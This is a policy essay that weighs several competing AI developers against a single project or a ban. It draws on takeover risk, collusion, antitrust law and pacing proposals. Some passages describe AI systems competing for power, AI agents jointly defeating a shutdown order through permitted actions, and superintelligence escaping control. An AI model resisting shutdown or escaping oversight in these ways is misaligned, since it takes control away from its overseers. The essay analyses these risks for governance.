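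Part of the objection is moral. A project powerful enough to take over the world leaves everyone else dependent on its goodwill, even if it treats them kindly. The other part concerns behaviour. People and organisations behave well partly because others reward them when they do and punish them when they don't. A sufficiently powerful project no longer faces that pressure. Its leaders hear less criticism, and their positions attract people who want power.

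Cotton-Barratt thinks much of the pressure would return if there were three such projects instead of one. Outsiders could buy capable AI and use their bargaining power to demand strong evidence that a developer's models had no secret loyalties. If one project misbehaved, the others could punish it and anyone who refused to help punish it. Leaders who expected this might never attempt a takeover.

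*Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), an essay by Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues against a plan that relies on good leaders. Under the plan, the companies that care most about alignment race ahead, pause just before AI becomes truly dangerous, make one system safe and release it shortly before less careful rivals catch up. Buterin objects that most sides in a conflict believe they are the good ones, so everybody could invoke a rule that lets whoever feels sure of being right race for control. If several developers remain, nobody has to decide which of them deserves to win. But a law that holds back the leader would also hold back the most careful company if that company were ahead.

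In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, the technologist and novelist Naam (2026) calls concentration of power the greatest risk from AI. Naam argues that several developers with closed models are much safer than one, that open-weight models add further protection, and that developers should use their AI systems to check other developers' systems. Naam also expects competition to last, because customers can switch between language models far more easily than between operating systems.

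In the "Plural" world Naam describes in *two ai futures to choose from*, almost everyone has powerful AI. A law requiring several developers would not guarantee this, because three companies could satisfy it while keeping their best models to themselves. *Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"* separates concentration in who develops AI, who provides it as a service and who controls it. One reader replied that whoever dominates development or services can cut everyone else off. On that view, widely shared control requires several developers, but having several does not guarantee it.

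Naam would reconsider if an AI model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction. Each additional developer could then cause extinction, even if the developers restrained one another well.

### When the AI systems themselves compete for power

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein make a related argument about AI systems that seek power. Suppose each new system has a 10 percent chance of sharing humanity's values. If one system defeats all others, humanity has a 10 percent chance of a good outcome. If a large population of systems survives, about a tenth of them will share humanity's values and can form coalitions with people and with other systems, much as small countries gain influence through alliances. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer a large population, but they admit that it could be worse if the systems fought long wars and people were caught in the middle.

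The argument is weaker when there are only a few systems. If each of three systems independently has a 10 percent chance of being aligned, the probability that at least one is aligned is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 percent, and the probability that at least one is misaligned is 99.9 percent. If the developers train their systems in similar ways, the chances are not independent, and all three may be misaligned together.

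Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also model when a second power would survive. The first needs some time to prepare an attack (A). The second starts later, by a lag (L), and then needs time to prepare a defence (D). The first wins if

A < L + D.

The defender has to make up for its late start, so it can lose even if defence is quicker than attack. In one of the paper's examples, the defender's average lag is 15 units of time, an attack takes 30 and a defence takes 3. The defender is usually ready with 12 units to spare, and the chance that only one power survives is about 0.3 percent. In another example, the lag is 60, an attack takes 6 and a defence takes 3, and the attacker wins almost every time.

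This suggests that a law should do more than require a minimum number of AI developers. It could also shorten the lag by limiting the leader's advantage, help rivals and the government prepare defences in advance, and slow an attack through inspections. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think it fairly likely that an attack will take less time than a defence, or less time than the lag. If so, the world they consider safer may also be harder to achieve.

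### If the rivals collude

Cotton-Barratt worries that a small number of projects could collude and become close to a single project. Automation would make this easier. If AI systems did most of the work at two companies, an agreement between a few executives might be enough, because there would be no large human staff to leak it.

Even if the companies colluded completely, the public would be roughly where a merger would have left it. The main difference is that people might be less vigilant because they believed the companies were watching one another. The conspirators would also have to trust each other, since any of them could expose the plot and destroy a competitor, or help with the coup and then turn on its partners. Collusion may be less likely between different kinds of developer. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), a proposal for rebalancing power in the age of AI, would have private,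 public and open-source development compete. A public laboratory and a private company would probably find it harder to agree on how to share power than two companies with the same investors.

Dangerous combinations can also arise without any agreement. In *Compute-Sovereignty Capture*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) analysed a simple model of five AI agents that run computing infrastructure. From a normal starting position, no agent alone could defeat a lawful shutdown order, but 10 of the 31 possible groupings could, using only actions each agent had permission to take. An inspector who approved each developer's systems separately could miss this kind of failure.

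### More leaders, more attempts

A second developer also means a second chief executive who might attempt a takeover. The public is safer only if the two companies reduce each other's chance of success by enough to outweigh that added risk.

Suppose, to use invented figures, that the head of a sole developer has a 10 percent chance of attempting a takeover, and half of such attempts succeed. The risk of a successful takeover is 5 percent. If there is a second developer whose leader is just as likely to try, and the presence of a rival cuts each attempt's chance of success to 20 percent, the total risk falls to about 4 percent. If it cuts the chance only to 30 percent, the total risk rises to about 6 percent. With two developers, each has to reduce the other's chance of success by more than roughly half for the total risk to fall. With three, the chance has to fall by more than about two thirds.

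Forethought suggests that many of the people who might seize power are probably opportunists, who would act only if they had an easy chance. A capable rival would remove some of those chances, which is a reason to expect fewer attempts. If each leader in the example became half as likely to try, the total risk would be about 3 percent, even with a 30 percent chance of success. But fear could lead to more attempts, since an executive who expected a competitor to seize power might move first.

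The comparison also understates the risk from a single project because it counts only one potential plotter. The project's director, the senior officials who oversee it, or the head of state could each attempt a coup. Merging two companies would remove one chief executive as a potential plotter, but it would give the remaining potential plotters control of a more powerful project.

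## The case for a single project, or for none

People who want a single AI project, or none, usually worry more about loss of control than about coups. They argue that if nobody knows how to make very capable AI safe, each extra developer the law keeps in business is another organisation that might build a system it cannot contain.

### One project with time to spare

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed an international body that would be the only organisation allowed to develop advanced AI. Member countries would ban all other training runs above a set amount of computing power. They suggested a limit of 10^24 operations. Cloud companies already record the size of the runs they host, so they could enforce the limit. Members would also restrict exports of advanced chips to countries that stayed out. AI for narrow jobs, such as reading medical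 scans, would remain legal.

Without competitors, the consortium could put safety first. It would first try to build a provably safe system that was only as capable as existing ones, and then increase its capability slowly. If it could not prove a system safe, it would stop and wait for new research. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that safer designs may perform worse, which is why they think a competitive market would favour unsafe ones. Stopping would also be simpler for a single project, which can halt on one decision, than for several companies, each of which has to trust that the others have halted too.

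*Taking control* (2023), a companion policy paper, pairs the consortium with a global cap on computing power and exempts the consortium from it. This exemption is hard to defend if the reason for the cap is that nobody can build AGI safely, because a secure international site does not make dangerous training runs safe. If runs just above the cap are harmless, countries will want to do them for their own purposes. The consortium's protection is its promise to go slowly and stop when in doubt, so its safety depends on whether its leaders keep that promise.

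Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) also proposes gaining time for safety, but by going faster first. A coalition led by the United States would fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than otherwise. Once far ahead, the project could slow down or pause while AI was rapidly improving AI, when Forethought thinks even a few months could be hugely valuable. Forethought accepts that AGI would probably arrive sooner as a result.

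Some supporters of a national project want to win the race to AGI. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). Such a program would be a single organisation like the consortium, but without the consortium's willingness to go slowly. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, contends that nuclear analogies of this kind are misdirecting AI policy.

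### How long is the lead?

Merging the American developers would end the race among them, but the merged project could pause only while it stayed ahead of everyone else. Estimates put the leading Chinese open models about three to seven months behind the closed ones. Unreleased models probably make the real gap longer, but a six-month pause might still use up most of it.

Combining the companies' chips and researchers could extend the lead. But it might not, because a large government project may be slow and bureaucratic, and China may respond. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that when one country races, its opponent becomes more likely to race. They add that governments that believe AGI brings world domination have a motive to start a war to stop an adversary from getting it. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence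 (AI far more capable than people), and want the United States to avoid provoking it. Chinese officials might not be able to tell a merger meant to make AI safer from one meant to beat them.

Domestic politics could also undermine the plan. A president who has persuaded the public to pay for a single project to beat China will find it hard to announce a pause just as the project nears its goal. Hadshar and Davidson, who tentatively oppose a merger, expect it to make the race with China worse.

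Hausenloy and colleagues would reduce this danger by having the United States and China sponsor the consortium together. Forethought presumes that the United States would refuse to include China as a founder, so it would leave China out at first and invite it to join later. Any country that stopped training frontier models would receive a share of the profits, cheap access to approved models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. Countries that kept training them would lose all AI-related trade with members.

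A merger would also leave some rivalry inside the project. Hausenloy and colleagues allow that the consortium might be a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each with its own scientific direction, because using a single site could slow safety research. Forethought would have the work contracted out to one or more existing companies, which might compete for the next contract. Teams in either arrangement could hurry to be first, but their common owner could order all of them to stop, and no team would lose customers by obeying. Separate companies are harder to stop because they have no common owner, and for the same reason one person cannot easily direct them all.

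### What became of the proposals

OpenAI once promised to help reduce the number of competitors voluntarily. Its 2018 charter warned that the late stage of AGI development could become a race without time for safety precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project", as quoted in index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*. The wording left OpenAI to decide whether a rival met these conditions.

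*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which OpenAI's chief executive published in April 2026, does not repeat the promise. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. The companies could resume competing once those problems were solved. Altman also says it would be much better for power to be decentralised among people than for a few companies to control superintelligence. The old promise may remain in the charter, which OpenAI agreed to publish under a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025), but a duty to publish the charter does not require OpenAI to assist a rival.

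The consortium is still only a proposal. Hausenloy and colleagues deliberately left political feasibility aside, and suggested that bans by the United States and a few other countries might lead to a treaty. A later plan, *AGI governance through multi sovereign deterrence*, builds on their work but centres on an international organisation that would control computing power.

A joint project has one encouraging precedent. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) examines Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. The United States could have built the network alone, but it wanted to win over developing countries during the Cold War and prevent a monopoly by the telephone company AT&T. It signed an interim agreement with a small group of allies in 1964, two years after Congress passed the founding law. The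 United States began with 60.1 percent of the votes, but needed another 12.5 percent from its allies to make important decisions. By 1969 the network covered the world.

Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade. It then lost business to regional satellites and fibre-optic cables, and its members privatised it in 2001. American control had weakened much earlier. The allies had accepted an American majority in return for a promise to renegotiate, and the permanent agreement of 1973 capped the American share at 40 percent.

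An AGI project might not share power so smoothly. Forethought's draft treaty would postpone the permanent agreement until as late as five years after AGI or 2045, whichever came first. By then the leading country might have systems that let it ignore its partners. Forethought's study of Intelsat does not claim that a joint AGI project is the right approach. The 2026 proposal tentatively calls a joint project the best feasible option, but Forethought shared it as unfinished research that its author did not plan to continue.

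In 2026, public debate in the United States was more about who should own the AI companies than about merging them. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) reports that President Trump named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as companies in which the government might take a stake, and that Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go further. In July, Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026) relayed a report that Altman had suggested a 5 percent government stake in each leading company.

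Others proposed full public ownership. The security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argued that the government should consider nationalising OpenAI and Anthropic if they proved financially unviable in the market, according to InternetUA's *Якщо “бульбашка” ШІ лусне* (2026). In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), Ackerman compared AI to a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not hold. Adam Thierer argued the opposite in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). At the start of December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were still separate companies owned by investors.

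Nationalisation could combine the drawbacks of a single project with those of several competing developers. If the government bought every developer but left them running separately, their teams might still race, and one owner could direct them all. A 5 percent stake would give the government a financial interest in the growth of companies it was supposed to restrain, but not that control.

### The unilateralist's curse

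More developers can mean more danger even if all of them are careful and well-meaning. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider several people who want what is best for everyone and can each do something that affects everyone. If each acts on their own judgement, someone will do it more often than is best, because only one person needs to think it is a good idea.

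*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) begins with a similar problem in auctions, the "winner's curse". The bidder who values the item most wins, so the winner has often overestimated its worth. Similarly, the developer that trains a dangerous model is likely to be the one that most underestimated the danger.

Suppose that a certain step, such as letting a model redesign itself without supervision, really is dangerous, and that each developer has a 5 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe. If N developers judge independently, the chance that at least one of them takes the step is

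1 − (1 − 0.05)^N.

In practice, developers will not judge independently, because they read the same research, use similar tests and hire one another's staff. If they always reached the same conclusion, the chance would stay at 5 percent however many developers there were. The middle column of the table shows an intermediate case, with a 50 percent chance that all the developers share one judgement and a 50 percent chance that they judge independently.

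| Developers | Independent judgement | Shared half the time | Always shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 10% | 7% | 5% |
| 3 | 14% | 10% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 14% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 23% | 5% |

If developers share the same judgement, each extra developer adds less risk, which weakens the argument for merging them. But they are also less useful as checks on each other, because a company with the same blind spot will not notice its competitor's mistake.

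The table assumes that a merged project would be as reliable as each of the companies it replaced. It might do better, with more time and no competitors, or worse, because fewer outsiders would be qualified to object. A merger of five independent developers would still reduce the risk unless it made the error more than four times as likely. The risk also grows with the number of decisions. A single project that faced ten such decisions, with an independent 5 percent chance of error each time, would have a 40 percent chance of making at least one mistake.

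Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity" rather than a merger. The principle would discourage people from acting alone. Suppose none of five developers may take the step unless at least three judge it safe. The chance that three or more are wrong is about 0.1 percent if their judgements are independent, compared with 5 percent for the single project, but it stays at 5 percent if they always agree.

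*The Unilateralist's “Curse” Is Mostly Good* defends people who act without waiting for everyone's consent. A helpful act is more likely to happen when more people can take it independently. If each of five developers had an independent 5 percent chance of finding a reliable way to detect misaligned AI, there would be a 23 percent chance that at least one found it, and the others could benefit if that developer shared the method. So the case for fewer developers depends on whether one dangerous system can do more harm than one good discovery can prevent. People who favour a single project often think it can, because they expect attacking people to be easier than protecting them.

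### Guarding one site or several

A thief who copied a frontier model's weights could run the model without the developer's safeguards. A single project would have fewer security systems to defend and could spend more on each. Hausenloy and colleagues imagine one of the most secure facilities on Earth, with no connection to the internet. Its researchers would work in separate groups, accept monitoring of their private lives and face prison if they leaked secrets. They cite the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak, as evidence that such secrecy is possible.

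The Manhattan Project is a poor example of a secure project, because although it kept its purpose from the public, Soviet spies, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, passed details of the bomb's design to Moscow. A single AI project would be an equally attractive target, and the attacks might start earlier and be more serious. It would also have more staff and buildings than any one company, and each is a possible way in. A government could instead require or provide strong security at several companies, though their defences would probably still be uneven.

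Suppose, hypothetically, that a spy agency has a 30 percent chance of stealing the weights from a single project. If there are three projects and it has an independent 15 percent chance against each, its chance of stealing at least one model is 39 percent. For three projects to be safer than one, the chance against each would have to fall below about 11 percent. Keeping developers separate therefore improves security only if it makes each of them a much harder or much less tempting target. On the other hand, a single theft from the sole project could eliminate the lead that justified the merger.

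A single project is also a more attractive target for a would-be autocrat, who might not need to steal anything if their office already had authority over the project. Forethought proposes dividing control among governments. Half the computing power would be outside the United States, and every founding country's leaders would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. If technically possible, each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, and decrypting them would require the agreement of two thirds of the founders.

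These are stronger protections than a promise of good behaviour, because they would work even if the project's managers objected. But the United States would have 52 percent of the votes, enough to decide all routine matters alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or which values to train into it, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of at least six of the nine founders. The encryption also has a gap, because the project has to decrypt its models to use them, and someone who seized a data centre at that point might be able to copy them.

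### The case for prohibition

By September 2026, Miotti, who helped design the consortium, was calling for a ban on superintelligent AI. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urges governments to act now instead of waiting for "another warning shot". On this view, the number of developers makes little difference, because a superintelligence that nobody could control would itself be the single actor.

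In Chapter 8 of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) describes AGI as "power-absorbing rather than power-granting", meaning that a company or government that built it to gain power would end up losing power to it. Rendall and colleagues apply the same idea to international relations. A state with a decisive advantage in superintelligence might place itself above all others, but if the system escaped control, it "might itself become the hierarch".

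If that is right, requiring several developers guards against the wrong danger. Three developers might prevent one another's executives from seizing power and still each build a system that none of them could stop. A single project could fail in the same way. Its only advantage would be the ability to halt development in time, and lawmakers who passed a ban would make that decision in advance.

Aguirre distinguishes AI that governments should ban from AI they should manage. The ban would mainly cover runaway progress to superintelligence. It would have to be international, because a company could escape a national ban by moving abroad. Powerful general-purpose AI already exists, so institutions would have to manage it.

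Aguirre would enforce the ban through the specialised chips that AI needs, using security features like those in mobile phones. A chip could report its location. It could also be made to connect only to chips on an approved list, which would limit the size of a cluster, or to require a licence for each additional amount of computing. If the authority in charge stopped renewing the licence, the model would stop running.

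That authority could then shut down any developer, a power that a would-be autocrat would want. Governments might reduce the danger by dividing the power to issue licences, as Forethought would divide the weights. They would also have to decide where to set the limit on computing power. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that better algorithms could make computing power a poor measure of capability, and would lower their limit over time. The problem already affects Forethought's draft treaty, which would require permission for training runs above 10^27 operations, more than ten times what most of the 2026 Claude models used. The treaty lets the project change the limit, but the project would have to do so before someone trained a dangerous model below it.

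Cheating is another problem for a ban. If one developer secretly broke the ban while all the others obeyed it, and managed to control the resulting system, it would have no equally capable rival. Supporters of a ban can reply that under a plurality requirement, several developers would openly work towards the same system, and that inspectors would find it easier to spot one large hidden project than to judge whether each of several legal ones was safe.

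Even if everyone obeyed a ban on superintelligence, less capable AI could still enable the coups that Forethought describes. If the ban allowed such systems, governments would still have to decide whether one company or several could build them.

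## The case for several developers under common rules, and the antitrust objection

A government could keep several developers and slow them all down. It would need a common rule that limits development and binds every developer, so that none gains by ignoring it. Supporters hope that rivals would still check one another but have less reason to hurry. In the United States, developers who agreed on a limit among themselves could break antitrust law, which keeps companies independent partly by forbidding them to agree on how much they will produce.

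### Amodei's speed limit

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives the most detailed plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He rejects a halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. He wants American companies to keep competing, but more slowly and under the same law.

Amodei thinks competition can also make companies safer through a "race to the top", in which rivals put more effort into safety because customers, staff or regulators reward it. Many recruits have joined Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, and Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Amodei writes that once a few have done so, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is an executive's account of their own company's influence. Rivals are also more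 likely to copy an easy practice than one that delays them by months.

Amodei does not expect a good example to be enough. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes the essay's warning that "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public. The law Amodei proposes would have five parts:

- Developers would assess the risks of each frontier model when they began training it or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
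- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a release, an internal use or a training run, but only through a defined procedure.
- Outside evaluators would work inside each company, with roughly the access of an employee.
- Developers would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to help build the next one.
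- An agency would hold back any model that reached a set level of capability without matching safety and security.

In *AI: Pacing 2.0*, Parekh (2026) compares the evaluators to examiners who work inside banks and describes the second and fifth parts together as close to a licence to train. A government could abuse such a licensing power.

The waiting period is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human involvement. It could also reduce the leader's advantage. Imagine two developers that each need four months to build a new model with the help of the last one, with the leader always finishing three months before the other. The leader has the better model three quarters of the time. If both had to wait three months before using a new model for research, each generation would take seven months, and the leader would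 have the better model only 43 percent of the time. If the leader waited and its rival did not, they would finish the next generation together. (In practice a wait would cost less, because developers can do some research with older models.)

Anthropic's voluntary wait is much shorter. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier. In the same example, waiting about half a month per generation would use up the leader's three-month lead after six generations. Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. Amodei called this delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

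In September 2026 Amodei had also suggested limiting the computing power that companies use for research. According to Parekh, Amodei now prefers capability thresholds because they reward companies for making models safer. The choice also affects how many developers stay near the frontier. A threshold stops the leader first, and the others can catch up until they reach it too. Limiting each company to the same fraction of its own computing power would slow them all but leave the company with the most chips ahead. But regulators can count chips more easily than they can measure capability, which has no agreed scale.

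An American limit would not bind Chinese developers, so Amodei would combine it with export controls on chips, a block on China's remote access to data centres, better protection for model weights and a crackdown on distillation (training one model on another's output). He also wants any federal law to be mainly a minimum standard, so that states could set stricter rules in most areas.

### OpenAI, Britain and the White House

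In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as Amodei's essay, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, accept that competition helps prevent a concentration of power. They still want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, explains that they want this because even a perfectly aligned system might be so far beyond human understanding that nobody could control it. The limits could rise as safety methods, especially monitoring, improved.

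*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman and Brockman want developers to agree on those limits. OpenAI argues that shared standards are essential so that cautious companies do not fall behind. Its proposal has no numerical limit, timetable or enforcer, and Altman and Brockman do not mention a role for government. OpenAI says it paused training of its most capable models in September for safety and security reviews.

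On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. These measures would not limit the pace of AI development, though governments could add such a limit. Because the G20 includes the United States and China, the compact could cover developers that an American law could not.

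The White House Accord on Super Intelligence already has the support of the leading American developers, but it demands much less. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia. Under the accord, each frontier developer should:

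- monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and use, and make sure they do not break into other systems
- have an internal team check that these controls work
- have an outside auditor or evaluator check them too
- have an independent committee of its board oversee the process and see that problems are fixed.

The accord does not limit how fast companies may develop AI, and it creates no new legal requirements, so a company would face no penalty under the accord for ignoring it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive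 order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president also spoke at the White House that day in favour of working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. If they used those meetings to discuss how quickly each company should train new models, they could break the law.

### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

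Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts treat some of these agreements as illegal per se, whatever their motive or effect. They include agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or cut output. A plaintiff who proves such an agreement does not have to show that it was unreasonable.

Under the rule of reason, a court examines what the agreement does to competition. The Supreme Court described three steps in *Ohio v. American Express* (2018). The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The defendants can then show that it also benefits competition. If they do, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the defendants could have achieved the same benefit with less harm to competition.

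An agreement among AI developers to train weaker models or delay training looks like an agreement to cut output. The developers could defend it as a safety standard, since courts usually judge product standards under the rule of reason.

Even under that rule they might lose. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court struck down the ban, holding that defendants may argue that a restriction helps competition, but not that competition itself is harmful. The case for slowing AI relies heavily on an argument of the second kind, that competition makes developers careless.

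The details of an agreement therefore matter. If developers promised not to release a model until it had passed certain tests, they could defend the promise as a quality standard that customers value. A promise not to train a stronger model before June would be much harder to defend. European law poses a similar problem. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies that limit "technical development", though it exempts some agreements that promote progress and share the benefits with consumers.

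The president's signature on the accord would not protect the companies. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known of and approved their scheme to raise petrol prices. The Supreme Court held that informal approval gave them no immunity.

### The lawsuit over "pacing the frontier"

On 18 September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company, also known as xAI) in the federal court for the Northern District of California, in a proposed class action that would also cover other users, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers* (2026). The plaintiffs, who live in Florida and California, allege that the companies illegally restrained competition by publicly agreeing to slow down, or "pace the frontier", as Law360 reports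 in *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*.

The case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, relies on the companies' public statements. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) notes that the complaint uses two in particular. Amodei had written that coordinating the pace of development would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for one.

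The plaintiffs can cite Amodei's statement as proof that the companies knew an agreement would be illegal, though the companies can also use it to show that they had not yet made one. Altman's statement is less helpful to the defence, but a company that says it will not wait for a waiver may still be planning to slow down on its own.

The plaintiffs must prove that the companies agreed with one another. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a complaint cannot rest on competitors' similar behavior alone, because each may have decided independently. OpenAI and Anthropic have since disclosed pauses in training, which the plaintiffs could present as evidence that the companies carried out an agreement, but Amodei described Anthropic's delay as the company's own decision. The plaintiffs must also show that the slowdown harmed them, for example because they paid the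 same price for models that improved more slowly.

A web search in December 2026 found no ruling in the case. Even if the claim is weak, it may discourage the companies from cooperating. A defendant that loses a private antitrust case pays three times the damages, and the Justice Department can prosecute per se violations as crimes.

A company can also face antitrust action over a proposal that no competitor accepts. In 2006 the FTC took action against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper advertising inserts, after its chief executive used a public call with investors to suggest terms for ending a price war. The FTC treated this as an unlawful invitation to collude. Asking competitors in an essay to slow down for safety has a different purpose, but the companies' lawyers will know about the Valassis case and may see a similar risk.

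### Requests for an exemption

Congress could remove the risk by passing an antitrust exemption. AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad one that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. As the title indicates, the administration believes the companies want to protect themselves from competitors.

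A bill that Senators Banks and Schiff introduced in July 2026 is much narrower. Jordan Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, describes it as a bipartisan proposal to exempt AI developers that share information about threats. On that description, companies could warn each other about a new way of stealing model weights but could not agree to delay their next models. This distinction helps keep developers independent, because companies can share a warning without giving up control over their own plans, whereas exchanging training schedules could help them coordinate.

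It is unclear how much the companies need an exemption. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), contributors debate whether existing law can tell genuine safety cooperation from a cartel or whether the agencies should issue clearer guidance. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues that companies have more room to work together on safety than the debate suggests, because several existing routes offer some protection. Miller is probably right about sharing test methods and reporting attacks, but an agreement on the speed of development is much riskier because it restricts what the companies compete to produce.

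### The critics' case

Some critics think the companies are using safety as an excuse to form a cartel, a group of competitors that agree to limit competition. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse", though they also discuss how companies could hold safety talks until Washington provides leadership. Zack Kass, a former OpenAI executive, accuses the AI giants of wanting "cartel-like policy" (Information Age, *AI giants 'want cartel-like policy', former OpenAI exec says*, 2026). The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) makes the same charge from the political right.

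A shared slowdown could be profitable. Frontier models are expensive to train, and each company spends so much partly because its rivals do. If they all trained less often, each could save money and sell its existing models for longer. Their ranking might also change less, which would benefit the leader. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was leading when Amodei called for a slowdown.

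Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading after Amodei announced the waiting period and the training delay. If investors thought Anthropic was only giving up part of its lead, the price should have fallen. They may have expected the whole industry to slow down, or thought a more careful company was a better investment, but one morning's trading is weak evidence for either explanation.

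The tools that would enforce a slowdown could also support a cartel. In *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964), the economist George Stigler argued that companies struggle to maintain a secret agreement if they cannot tell when one of them is cheating. Published capability scores, outside evaluators and regular meetings could help AI developers detect cheating. They might then coordinate on prices or customers as well as safety, the collusion that Cotton-Barratt fears.

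Cooperation on safety has led to accusations of this kind before. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the largest American carmakers, alleging that they had used a joint research agreement on pollution controls to delay introducing them. The companies settled without admitting wrongdoing.

Critics also worry about regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it should oversee. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that Sacks applied the term to Amodei's November plan. The developers employ most of the people who understand frontier models, so an agency may have to rely on their advice or hire their former staff. Its officials may also hesitate to offend companies where they hope to work. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University whom Stanton interviewed, stresses the need for AI expertise that AI companies do not own.

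A law can also harm small companies even if nobody captures the regulator. If testing, security and evaluators cost every developer $100 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.2 percent of it on compliance, while one with $500 million would spend 20 percent. Investors might avoid a start-up if an agency could stop it from training its first competitive model. According to Jordan Mills, critics suspect that Anthropic and OpenAI are seeking regulation partly to protect themselves from smaller rivals. If the critics are right, a common rule could eliminate the developers that a plurality requirement is supposed to preserve.

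*FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* (Law360) reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, questions the companies' sincerity because they want both regulation and an antitrust exemption. The two requests fit together awkwardly, because companies that obey a government speed limit do not need permission to agree on one. The companies could reply that they need the exemption until Congress acts, which may take years. Cohen expects the Trump administration to veto any AI regulation that the new Democratic Congress passes. Amodei's proposals have also been poorly received outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026).

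The critics disagree about what should happen instead. Sacks welcomed the voluntary accord. Karpf thinks a race among a few unrestrained companies is likely to produce the worst outcomes, and questions whether the industry should regulate itself at all. A critic can therefore oppose an antitrust exemption and still support a speed limit imposed by law.

### A private agreement or a public rule

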